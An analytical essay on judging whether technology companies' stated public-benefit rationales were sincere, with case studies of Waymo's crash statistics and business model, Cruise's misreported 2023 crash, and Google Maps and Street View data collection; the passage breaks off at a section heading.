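# What technology ventures said they were for, what they became, and how far to believe AI developers' stated safety motives

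## What is being compared, and what would count as a mismatch

Companies that build new technology often say they are doing it for a public good, such as fewer road deaths or easier access to information. Several AI developers say that safety is the reason they exist. Years later, a company's products, customers and contracts may not look much like what it announced. If so, what can we conclude about its honesty?

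A mismatch between what a company said it was for and what it became shows little on its own. The company may have lied, but it may also have run out of money and changed course, had two reasons and mentioned only the more appealing one, or discovered by chance a use for its product that nobody there had thought of.

A company's *stated rationale* is the reason it gives in public for starting or running a venture. Its *realized strategy* is what it did with the venture, judging by its products, revenue, contracts and use of data. A mismatch is a difference between the two large enough to need an explanation, whatever that explanation turns out to be.

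### Motive, policy and effect

People arguing about corporate sincerity often fail to distinguish a person's motive, an organization's policy and a venture's effect. For example, a hypothetical company sells bicycle helmets with a crash sensor that calls an ambulance when the rider is hurt. The founder's motive is personal, because her brother died by the roadside waiting for help. Five years later, the board adopts a policy of selling riders' location records to insurers, which directors can do without ever having heard of the brother. The venture's effect is whether fewer cyclists die, and that depends on the sensor and the ambulance service at least as much as on anyone's intentions.

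Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about the others. Accident statistics can show that the helmet works, but a founder who cared only about money could have built the same helmet. Contracts and budgets show policy. The evidence for motive is mostly private letters and messages, and people aren't always fully honest even in those.

### Benefit claims and restraint claims

The helmet company might tell buyers that its sensor will save cyclists' lives. That is a *benefit claim*, meaning a claim that the product itself will do public good. The company might also promise never to sell riders' location records, whatever an insurer offers. That is a *restraint claim*, meaning a claim that the company will limit its product, its data use or its pace even when that costs money.

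Earning money does not by itself contradict a benefit claim, since the company has to sell helmets to save anyone. Even an unannounced line of business, such as selling maps of dangerous junctions to city planners, does not contradict it. Evidence that the sensor does not work would count against the claim, as would evidence that the company switched off the ambulance call for customers who stopped paying a subscription. But earning money can itself breach a restraint claim, and a single contract with an insurer would be enough to do so.

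The company also has more control over whether it sells the records than over whether cycling gets safer. A benefit claim can therefore fail because the company was too optimistic, while a broken restraint claim involves somebody's choice. Even so, a choice in year six is weak evidence of what anyone intended in year one. Either claim can be cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker whether it is true or false. A costly signal, an act much harder or more expensive for an insincere party than for a sincere one, is better evidence.

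### Later uses that nobody planned

A profitable business may not have been planned, though observers tend to assume it was. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, gave management scholars terms for this distinction. A *deliberate* strategy is one that a company carries out as intended. An *emergent* strategy is a pattern in the company's choices that forms despite its leaders' intentions, or without any. Mintzberg and Waters placed real strategies on a continuum between the two, with labels ranging from "planned" to "imposed".

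Scholars have argued for decades about where on that continuum to put Honda's arrival in the United States. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron (2016) re-examined the case in *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda*, using company recordings and a new interview. Honda sent Kihachiro Kawashima to Los Angeles in 1959 with 300 motorcycles. Head office expected the larger models to sell and had low hopes for the 50cc Super Cub. But American riders wore out the larger machines, causing clutch failures and oil leaks. Kawashima had to recall the faulty models, which left him with the Super Cub. By 1966 Honda had 63% of the American market for lightweight motorcycles.

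The Boston Consulting Group, which the British government hired in 1975 to explain the collapse of the country's motorcycle industry, concluded that Honda had followed a deliberate philosophy of high sales volume. In 1984 Richard Pascale interviewed the founders of Honda's American subsidiary, who said they had arrived with few instructions and had promoted the Super Cub because customers were interested in it. Richard Rumelt, reviewing the dispute in 1996, thought neither side had the data to settle it, because the consultants' figures could not prove intention and Pascale's interviews could not rule out a coherent logic over the whole twenty years.

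Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron's own reading fits neither label. When the department store Montgomery Ward offered to sell 650 Super Cubs a year, Kawashima refused without consulting Takeo Fujisawa, his superior in Japan. They argue that he made such decisions by inferring from Fujisawa's past conduct what Fujisawa would probably want. They also point out that a choice can be deliberate for the manager who makes it and emergent for head office. So a sentence like "the company always meant to sell the data" is incomplete unless the writer says who at the company meant to.

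Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, is more pessimistic and argues that even hindsight cannot separate design from opportunism in a successful strategy. He is probably right that we can't tell how much each contributed. But judging honesty only requires knowing whether the people who gave the public reason were acting on a different one at the time, and documents from the period can sometimes settle that.

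### Four explanations, and the evidence for each

Any given case has four candidate explanations. They can overlap within one company, since a founder may be sincere while a colleague is not.

| Explanation | What it means | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale kept | The company did what it said, and any other business grew alongside | Spending and product decisions still follow the stated aim, even where a cheaper course was available | The company dropped the aim whenever it cost money |
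| Drift | Aims changed after a sincere start, under pressure from costs, investors or competitors | The change follows a dated event such as a funding crisis, and earlier internal papers match the public reason | Papers from before the event already describe the later use |
| Mixed motives | Public-benefit and commercial aims were both present from the start, whether or not the company announced both | Early plans name both aims, with staff and money behind each | Nobody spent anything on the public aim |
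| Pretext | The speakers knew that the stated rationale was not a real reason for the venture | A dated internal plan gives a different purpose, or staff went looking for a reason after the decision | Staff argued from the stated aim in private, with no audience to impress |

In California, breaking a promise is some evidence that a person never intended to keep it, but it is not enough to prove fraud. A promise implies an intention to perform, so a person who promises without that intention misrepresents a fact. Direct evidence of a person's intention is rare. In a 1991 passage reproduced by the legal-research company Alexi, a state appeals court accepted that later conduct, such as a failure to act promptly on a pledge, has some value as evidence. But it also repeated the rule from the Supreme Court of California's *Tenzer v. Superscope, Inc* (1985) that proof of intent takes "something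 more than nonperformance". In another case that Alexi excerpts, the plaintiffs could show only that someone had said a credit sequence would be fixed and that nobody fixed it. The court would not infer fraud from what might have been negligence.

Courts have reason to set a high bar for fraud because it carries penalties, but a reader deciding how far to trust a company's next promise can reasonably apply a lower one. A pledge can also fall between sincerity and pretext. A company may carelessly pledge restraint without working out whether it can afford it, with no firm intention to keep the pledge but no intention to break it either.

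Mixed motives and pretext are the hardest pair to tell apart. A dispute over the American census helps show the difference because much of the internal record became public. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce decided to add a question about citizenship. He said he was responding to the Justice Department, which wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in elections. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), started from a settled rule that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason simply because the agency might also have had unstated ones. Under that rule, mixed motives are ordinary and do not prove pretext.

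The evidence also included more than 12,000 pages of documents. They showed that the Secretary had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no hint that voting rights were involved. His policy director did not know why he wanted it and thought the job was to "find the best rationale". The director first approached two offices that have no role in enforcing the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division expressed interest only after the Secretary had contacted the Attorney General himself. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter of request, and the Justice Department later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. The justices thought no single step was improper, but they considered the steps together and found a "significant mismatch" between the decision and the reason given for it.

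Two features of that ruling also apply to companies. The trial court had described the Secretary's real reasons as unknown, so it is possible to show that a stated reason was not the real one without discovering the real one. The justices had also held that the decision itself was reasonable on the evidence before him, so a defensible policy can come with a false explanation. But companies seldom hand over 12,000 pages of records, as the government did in that case, so outsiders will miss some pretexts. If nobody has been able to look for an incriminating plan, the lack of one is little evidence that the company's stated reason is the real one.

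The dates on documents matter because people often misremember strategy. In *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been. In 58% of cases the later account disagreed with the earlier one, whether from faulty memory or from a wish to look good. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) reexamined the study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and thought the problem less serious, provided that researchers use a reliable measure. Most founders' recollections come from interviews and memoirs, which don't use one. Even the Honda witnesses differ on simple facts. Kawashima told Pascale that Sears had offered to sell the motorcycles, but his head of sales remembered Montgomery Ward, not Sears. In 1998 Kawashima named both.

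### Picking the failures, and reading a plan backwards

We can't tell whether speeches about the public good are a warning sign by looking only at companies that later sold customers' data. Suppose 80 of an industry's 100 companies began with such speeches, and 8 of those 80 later sold data, as did 2 of the other 20. Eight of the ten companies that sold data had made speeches, but the rate of selling is 10% in both groups, so the speeches don't help predict which companies will sell data.

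In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes made the general argument against choosing cases by their outcome in political science, where scholars who wanted to understand revolutions often studied only revolutions. She tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time. The criticism can go too far, and *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, traces some of the disputes to disagreement about what the outcome is and what the proper comparison would be. A single case can still show the order in which things happened inside one company. Self-driving cars, digital mapping and smart speakers are famous ventures, not a random sample, so they can show how a business departs from its stated rationale or stays consistent with it, but not how often either happens.

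The other error comes from knowing the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes, and told some of them which outcome had "really" happened. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. Students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Across all 24 such comparisons, being told an outcome made it seem more likely, roughly doubling its odds on average.

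The outcome students believed in also affected which facts they thought mattered. That British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses seemed important to students who believed the British had won, and much less so to those who believed the Gurkas had. Similarly, an early memo about advertising could seem more important once a venture depends on advertising revenue. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they largely failed. The size of the effect is less certain than the paper's fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. Whatever the size of the effect, an easy precaution is to read the documents in the order they were written and ask what each would have led a reader to expect at the time.

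People are more likely to judge a side effect intentional when it is harmful. In a 2003 survey, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who approves a profitable plan and says he does not care what it does to the environment. When the plan did damage, 82% of respondents said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he had helped it intentionally when the plan did good, although his attitude was the same. *The Group Knobe Effect*, by Michael and Szigeti, built on this finding to study how people ascribe intentions, blame and praise to groups. A company whose sideline hurt people is therefore likely to look as if it had planned the sideline, even if the same evidence would have suggested luck had the sideline helped them.

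## Self-driving cars: launch promises against business and crash records

On October 9, 2010, Google announced that its engineers had built self-driving cars and had been testing them on California roads. Sebastian Thrun, the Stanford roboticist in charge, wrote the company's blog post. TechRadar quoted him as saying that Google hoped to reduce crashes, wasted time and carbon emissions by changing how people use cars. VentureBeat noted that Thrun had also co-invented Street View. The cars relied on maps that Google had collected with the same technology.

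Weintraub (2010), in *Would you let Google drive you to work?*, reproduced Google's more specific claims. Traffic accidents killed more than 1.2 million people a year, and Google believed its technology could reduce that number, "perhaps by as much as half". Google also said self-driving cars would transform car sharing, so people would use cars significantly less. It said convoys, which it called "highway trains", would save energy and let major roads carry more people. Americans spent an average of 52 minutes of each working day commuting, and Google said they could spend that time more productively.

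All of these claims are about benefits, and none is a promise of restraint. A crash rate as high as that of human drivers would contradict the claim about deaths, and added traffic would contradict the claim about car use.

Thrun also had a personal reason. The Los Angeles Times' *Google's Driverless Car project is personal for engineer Sebastian Thrun* (2011) quotes a talk from that year in which he said he had lost his best friend to a car accident at 18 and then decided to dedicate his life to saving a million people every year. He was promoting the project at the time, so the talk is weaker evidence of his motive than a private letter would be. But this would be a strange story to invent, and nothing in the later record gives reason to doubt it.

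### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent Alphabet, in December 2016. Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had.

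For its side of the comparison, Waymo starts with the crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires from every operator of self-driving cars. Operators must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. When a report includes an alleged serious injury or death, Waymo also asks for the police report. It counts the crash if the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, even if the other driver was at fault.

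To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo's researchers use police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates. They count only passenger vehicles on the types of road in the Waymo figures, which excludes freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. This weighting can matter a lot because crash risk varies widely from place to place. The human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

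The researchers also have to use the same unit for human drivers and for Waymo. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the human total includes both vehicles' miles. When a Waymo collides with somebody else's car, Waymo's total includes only the Waymo's miles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human *crashes* by human miles would make people look almost twice as safe as they are. Waymo therefore divides crashed vehicles by miles for both human drivers and its own cars.

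The counts below follow from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |

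Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.82%. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives about 58 expected crashes, so there were about 3 actual crashes. Over 271.3 million miles, that is 0.011 actual crashes per million miles, compared with 0.214 expected.

With only three crashes, luck could explain part of the gap. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. But even 8.8 crashes would be 85% fewer than 58, so luck can't explain most of the gap.

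Waymo's advantage does not depend entirely on how it estimated the risk in San Francisco, which accounts for about 33 of the 58 expected crashes. In the other four areas together, Waymo had one serious crash where human drivers would have had about 25. The advantage has also not shrunk as the company has expanded. Waymo's February funding announcement, *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), reported a 90% reduction over 127 million miles, less than half the present distance.

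### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo does this analysis itself, although outsiders can check most of it. The crash reports are public, Waymo publishes their identification numbers along with its mileage, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. Waymo marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, which weakens the analysis. With only three serious crashes on the list, a couple of late reports would noticeably change the percentage, though not the conclusion.

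Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. For the "any injury" row, Waymo raises the human rate to reflect a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably favors the human drivers in those comparisons.

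Comparing Waymo with the average human driver sets a low bar, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re that used a harder comparison, with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those newer cars. No equivalent comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

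Waymo's cars also often travel with nobody inside to hurt, which explains part of the reduction in injuries, as Waymo accepts. But it can't explain most of it. Airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. An empty car also doesn't protect pedestrians, yet Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where the benchmark implies about 93.

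The figures don't cover freeways, where Waymo has too few miles for a comparison, or snow, which its current cities hardly get. They also provide little evidence about deaths, the subject of Google's original claim. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 42,500 people died on American roads in 2022, or roughly 1.3 for every 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, too few to distinguish a halving of the death rate from chance. Waymo includes deaths in its count of serious crashes but does not yet report them separately.

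Crash counts leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus while its red lights are flashing. The school district in Austin documented 19 of these violations by Waymo cars. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and said it had finished installing the fix by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation in January, when a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

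The school bus incidents are a serious failing, and an excellent crash rate does not excuse them. A car can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be worse than a careful person at one task. Still, the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on city streets in five American metropolitan areas. Google's claim that the technology had the *potential* to halve road deaths looks reasonable.

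Waymo has had a tiny effect on global road deaths so far, because all the miles it has driven without a human driver come to less than one ten-thousandth of the miles driven in the United States in a single year.

### Time, car use and emissions

Waymo has freed people's time in a narrow sense. Its passengers can read or sleep, which saves time for those who would otherwise have driven, but not for those who would have taken an ordinary taxi. Google's example in 2010 was the commuter who spends 52 minutes a day getting to and from work. Waymo sells single rides, not cars, and its average ride in California in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.25 miles.

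The record on car use is worse. In 2014 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin still hoped that self-driving cars would reduce car ownership, parking and congestion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Chief Sees End to Individual Car Ownership* (2014). In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) examined Waymo's filings with California's Public Utilities Commission. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the state had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Total miles rose by 18% while rides fell by 3%.

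Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles to give 4.08 million rides, or about 8.2 miles per ride. A person who takes a Waymo for a 4.25-mile trip therefore adds nearly twice as many miles of traffic as she would by driving herself.

Some of this may be temporary. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new territory, and that Waymo may still have been recovering from a pause of more than two months in freeway driving. The share of miles with a passenger had earlier risen from 45% to about 58%. Human ride-hailing drivers also travel without passengers, for about 41% of their miles in Henao and Marshall's 2019 study of Denver. So Waymo's cars add traffic in roughly the way that ride-hailing already did, rather than "significantly reducing car usage".

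Waymo responds by citing studies in which shared self-driving cars could greatly reduce the number of vehicles and the total distance they drive. Those studies concern a future in which people give up their own cars, and we can learn very little about whether that will happen from a fleet of about 4,000 taxis. The California filings don't show how the taxis affect total traffic either, because they don't record how each passenger would otherwise have traveled.

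The extra miles reduce Waymo's safety benefit but do not eliminate it. At Waymo's overall rate, a million rides of 8.2 miles each would lead to about 5.5 injury crashes. A million people driving themselves 4.25 miles each would have about 16. Waymo would therefore have about two-thirds fewer injury crashes per trip, compared with 82% fewer per mile. This assumes that every ride replaces a drive. If the passenger would have walked or taken the bus, nearly all of the 8.2 miles are extra.

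Google expected self-driving cars to cut carbon emissions by reducing driving and by forming highway trains. Waymo runs no highway trains, and there is no sign yet of less driving. Its cars are electric and should emit less per mile than gasoline cars, but they are empty for half of their miles. Whether they reduce emissions overall depends on what the rides replaced and how the electricity was generated, and the public filings don't include either.

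### From research project to paid rides

The Los Angeles Times' *Google is testing self-driving cars* (October 2010) said it was unclear how Google would profit from the cars, but pointed out that a company with $30 billion in cash could afford to experiment. Weintraub guessed that the money might come from advertising, with a car taking its passengers past a particular restaurant or stopping at a sponsored gas station.

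But Google soon began to put a value on the project. According to a Bloomberg story in The Independent, Google introduced an unusual pay plan in 2010, soon after unveiling the car. Some of the team received bonuses and equity in the project on top of their salaries, and Google held these awards in a special entity. After several years, it multiplied them by a figure based on periodic valuations of the project and paid out some or all of the total. One employee had four years of awards multiplied by 16.

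This plan is the best evidence of when Google had commercial aims. A valuation is a judgment about what a business could be worth, so within months of the announcement, at the latest, Google was rewarding engineers for building something valuable. Thrun's post had given only public benefits as the goal, but the plan does not show that those benefits were a cover story. Thrun, who said he wanted to save a million lives a year, helped design the plan, and he could easily have wanted both the public benefits and a valuable business.

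The story's sources are unnamed, and they did not know which measures determined the valuations. The plan also came after the project began in 2009, so it can't show what Google's leaders had in mind when they approved the work.

The plan partly backfired as an incentive. Google paid several people millions of dollars in late 2015, when a public robotaxi service was still years away, and some of them no longer needed a job. Departures rose in 2016. Alphabet moved everyone to a more uniform pay structure when it set up Waymo that December.

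Google continued to emphasize the project's benefits to society. In a 2015 securities filing quoted by Fortune (2015), Brin told investors that Google hoped to make roads far safer and transportation more affordable and accessible. *Waymo*, a short history on the website of Alphabet's research division, X, now describes the project as starting in 2009 as an experiment in road safety. That account of its origin omits the goals of saving time and cutting carbon emissions, both prominent in 2010.

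Waymo began charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018. It says it gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion and said it was now "scaling a commercial reality". By early November it had about 4,000 vehicles and was giving more than 500,000 rides a week, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) reported that the company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, using a $5 billion loan from October.

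Waymo is not yet profitable. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and several smaller ventures had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.05 billion. I don't think losses like these prove public spirit, and the investors' behavior suggests otherwise. Sacra estimates that Waymo's annual revenue was running at about $355 million in February, so the investors paid roughly 355 times revenue. People pay that much because they expect very large profits later.

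### Cabin cameras and advertising

The advertising question arose again in April 2025, when Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps, discovered a draft Waymo privacy page. The draft described using video from cabin cameras, linked to riders' identities, to train generative AI. It also mentioned sharing data to tailor advertisements, with a way for riders to opt out. Waymo said the page contained placeholder text that misdescribed the feature, and that it had no plans to use the camera data for targeted advertising.

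Waymo's explanation may well be true, and the privacy policy it has adopted is better evidence of what it does than an unreleased draft. Under the version that Waymo (2025) updated that November, the company records video inside the car during trips, but records sound only when a rider calls support or turns on the microphones. It may use riders' information to personalize advertisements, and in some cases may disclose it to others to help tailor them. Waymo's notice to Californians lists cabin video among the information the company collects and personalized advertising among its purposes, and does not rule out using the video for such advertising.

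Waymo makes one claim of restraint, that it will not share riders' personal information with Google for Google's own purposes without consent. But it exempts the disclosures listed elsewhere in the policy, which include those for tailoring advertisements. Residents of some American states can opt out of targeted advertising and of the sale or sharing of their data.

None of this shows that anyone has used cabin video to sell advertising. Lawyers often write privacy policies to cover things a company may never do. But Waymo's 2025 denial was about its plans, and the policy would let it change those plans without breaking a promise. So far, Waymo's revenue comes from fares, and Weintraub's 2010 guess is unconfirmed.

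### Whether safety talk crowds out other remedies

Companies might do harm by presenting self-driving cars as *the* answer to road deaths, even if the cars are safe. Bailey and Erickson accused the industry of this in *Selling AI*, a 2019 article in Issues in Science and Technology. They objected to how companies used safety to sell the cars, but did not dispute that the cars were or could be safe.

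Part of the complaint was that the safety claims were exaggerated. In 2010 Google suggested that the technology might halve the 1.2 million annual road deaths worldwide. By 2018 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, predicted that self-driving cars would prevent 1.25 million deaths a year, the entire global total. Bailey and Erickson pointed out that this assumes the cars will work everywhere. Many Indian roads have few markings and are in constant disrepair, and the chairman of India's largest carmaker doubted that the technology could cope with drivers who ignore the rules.

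The more important part was the neglect of alternatives. American road deaths had peaked in 1972 and then fallen for decades without any AI, thanks to seat belts, airbags, better roads and campaigns against drunk driving. Bailey and Erickson favored the "Safe System" approach, in which engineers assume that people will make mistakes and design roads so that those mistakes don't kill. Roundabouts, for example, slow traffic and prevent the worst kinds of collision. Minnesota adopted the approach, and its road deaths fell by 40% in ten years. Poorer countries can use it too, even where a self-driving car couldn't handle the roads.

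In 2019 the safety benefit of self-driving cars was mostly a forecast, but Waymo's crash data now show a large measured one. The effect also compares well with that of automatic emergency braking. Waymo notes that such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. It therefore reduces crashes overall by roughly one-eighth, compared with Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes.

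But a percentage reduction per mile is the wrong measure for choosing between remedies, because it leaves out how many miles each remedy covers and how much it costs. A roundabout protects everybody who uses the junction, including people who will never be able to afford a robotaxi. The crash data also come from well-marked American streets, so they are not evidence against the point about India.

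Waymo also replies that society doesn't have to choose, since private investors pay for its cars. That is right about money, but Bailey and Erickson's claim was about attention. Testing it would require evidence that a city or legislature put off safer roads because it expected self-driving cars. They quoted many enthusiastic officials and consultants but did not document such a case. I think the crowding-out effect is plausible but unproven.

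### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, was Waymo's main American rival and marketed itself on safety even more aggressively. General Motors asked readers of a 33-page report to imagine a world with zero crashes. In July 2023 Cruise declared in full-page newspaper advertisements that humans are terrible drivers.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Then, with the woman trapped underneath, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

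Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. They already knew about the dragging but did not mention it. They planned to let a video of the crash show it, but poor internet connections seem to have kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

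Investigators differed somewhat on how deliberate this was. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

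The human driver caused the original collision, and one terrible crash would not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. The false report is more damaging to Cruise's safety claims, because regulators and the public depend on companies to report what their cars do. Waymo's crash comparison also starts with reports that Waymo writes, which is one reason it matters that the company publishes the individual cases.

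### Which explanation fits each company

Waymo's record best fits mixed motives, with the safety aim largely kept. The pay plan shows that the project had a commercial aim by late 2010, and the crash record shows that the company built something that does much of what Thrun said it would. The promises about car use and emissions have not yet come true. Overoptimism is enough to explain that, and there is no evidence that anybody at Google disbelieved the promises at the time.

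We can't tell from the crash record which motive mattered more. A robotaxi company needs passengers and permits, as Cruise found out, so it would try hard to avoid crashes even if it cared only about fares. We would learn more from a case in which safety was expensive. Waymo may be facing one now, since it plans to expand its fleet fivefold while NHTSA investigates whether its fix for driving near school buses worked.

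Cruise is harder to classify because most of the public evidence concerns a few weeks in 2023. Lying about a crash does not show that Cruise's founders never cared about safety, and nothing else in the published findings does either. I think the company most likely drifted from its safety aims under competitive pressure. But mixed motives from the start would have looked much the same from outside, and telling the two apart would require Cruise's internal papers from its early years.

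## Mapping: regulators' findings and later uses of the data

Google launched Maps on February 8, 2005, as an experimental service covering only the United States. Users could drag the map, get driving directions and look for businesses. Hicks (2005), in *Google Launches Maps with Local Ties*, gave the example of typing "sushi" and "New York" to mark sushi restaurants on the map. Marissa Mayer, then Google's director of consumer web products, said the company had become active in local search and wanted a rich map to support it.

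The stated rationale in 2005 was therefore largely commercial. Google already made its money by showing advertisements beside search results, and local businesses will pay to appear beside a search for a dentist or a restaurant. By October, Google had merged Maps with its local search service under the name Google Local (Google, 2005). Mayer's examples this time were directions to a pharmacy and reviews of dim sum restaurants.

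Google's later account makes the start of Maps sound less commercial. In a fifteenth-anniversary post, Google described the original Maps as a way to help people get from one point to another and left out the reason Mayer had given. That description isn't false, but it might lead readers to think local business search came later.

Street View followed on May 29, 2007, with street-level photographs of San Francisco, New York, Las Vegas, Miami and Denver. In *Introducing... Street View!*, Chau (2007) said that detailed maps help people understand the world's geographic information. Google's press release (2007) suggested more practical uses, such as checking out a restaurant before arriving or zooming in on bus stops. Street View plainly delivered these modest benefits. Neither announcement said whether the camera cars would collect anything besides photographs.

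### Advertising, developers and the 2018 price change

Google announced its first map advertisements on March 30, 2006, about 13 months after the launch. eWeek's *Google Maps Out Its Ad Future* described small icons, such as coffee cups and shopping bags, that appeared at the advertiser's location and opened to show an address and phone number. A Google product manager said the company planned to put them on Google Local first, and indicated that they could spread to other features that used maps.

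That August, Google added about 12,000 coupons from the direct-mail company Valpak to its map searches. Merchants could offer coupons for free, but according to BetaNews' *Google Offers Coupons on Map Search* (2006), Google hoped the coupons would increase advertising revenue. In 2011, Google introduced AdWords Express for local businesses that had never advertised online (Google, 2011). A business wrote an advertisement, and Google chose which searches would trigger it and showed it beside search results and in Maps.

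None of this suggests that Google's stated purpose for Maps was a pretext. Google included local search at launch, gave it as a reason for the product, and announced each kind of advertising when introducing it. Someone who disliked advertising could fairly object to the result, but could not fairly accuse Google of hiding the purpose.

Developers were the other source of income. In mid-2005 Google released an interface that let other websites embed its maps, and by 2020 more than 5 million websites and apps were using its mapping services every week. Access was free at first, but Google later began to charge the heaviest users, and in 2018 it raised prices sharply for many of the rest.

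Before the 2018 change, a website could load a standard interactive map 25,000 times a day for free, and each further thousand loads cost 50 cents. Afterwards, each thousand loads cost $7, and Google gave every customer a $200 monthly credit, enough for about 28,500 loads a month. A site with 100,000 loads spread evenly over a month went from paying nothing to paying $500 after the credit.

Developers who had built their sites around free maps had reason to be annoyed by the price change. But it does not by itself show that Google broke its word, because offering something for free is not a promise to keep it free. It does show that a company's early generosity gives people little protection unless the company also commits to future terms.

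### What the Street View cars recorded

The Street View cars also carried Wi-Fi antennas. Every Wi-Fi router broadcasts identifiers, such as a network name and a hardware number. If a company knows where each router is, a phone can calculate its position from the routers it detects, even where satellite positioning fails. Google wanted a database of routers for this purpose, so the cars recorded the identifiers, along with details such as signal strength and channel.

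The cars also captured *payload data*, the content people were sending, from unencrypted networks. This included emails, passwords, photographs and documents. *In re Google Inc. Street View Electronic Communications Litigation* (Bade, 2021), a federal appeals court opinion, put the total at about three billion frames, or small units of wireless data, of which about 300 million contained payload data. The collection ran from 2007 to 2010 and covered many countries.

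In 2010 Google twice changed its account of what the cars had collected, according to Dark Reading's *FCC slaps Google with a $25,000 fine for obstructing its investigation*. In April, after European regulators had asked about the data, Google's global privacy counsel, Peter Fleischer, wrote that the cars recorded network names and hardware numbers but no payload data. In May the company admitted that they had been recording payload data, called this a mistake, and said the data was often fragmentary. In October it acknowledged that the cars had in some cases captured whole emails and passwords.

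Each correction made the story worse for Google, which naturally made people suspicious. But the sequence would have been the same whether Google was discovering the facts late or admitting them reluctantly. The only way to tell was to find out who inside Google had known.

Early investigations didn't settle this, partly because regulators had looked at different data. Out-Law News' *Google did not misleadingly manipulate Street View data that ICO inspected* reports that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office inspected data from Google and concluded in July 2010 that the company was unlikely to have collected much personal information. After Canada's privacy commissioner found complete emails and passwords, the British office reopened the case and decided that there had been a significant breach of the law.

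### The engineer's design document

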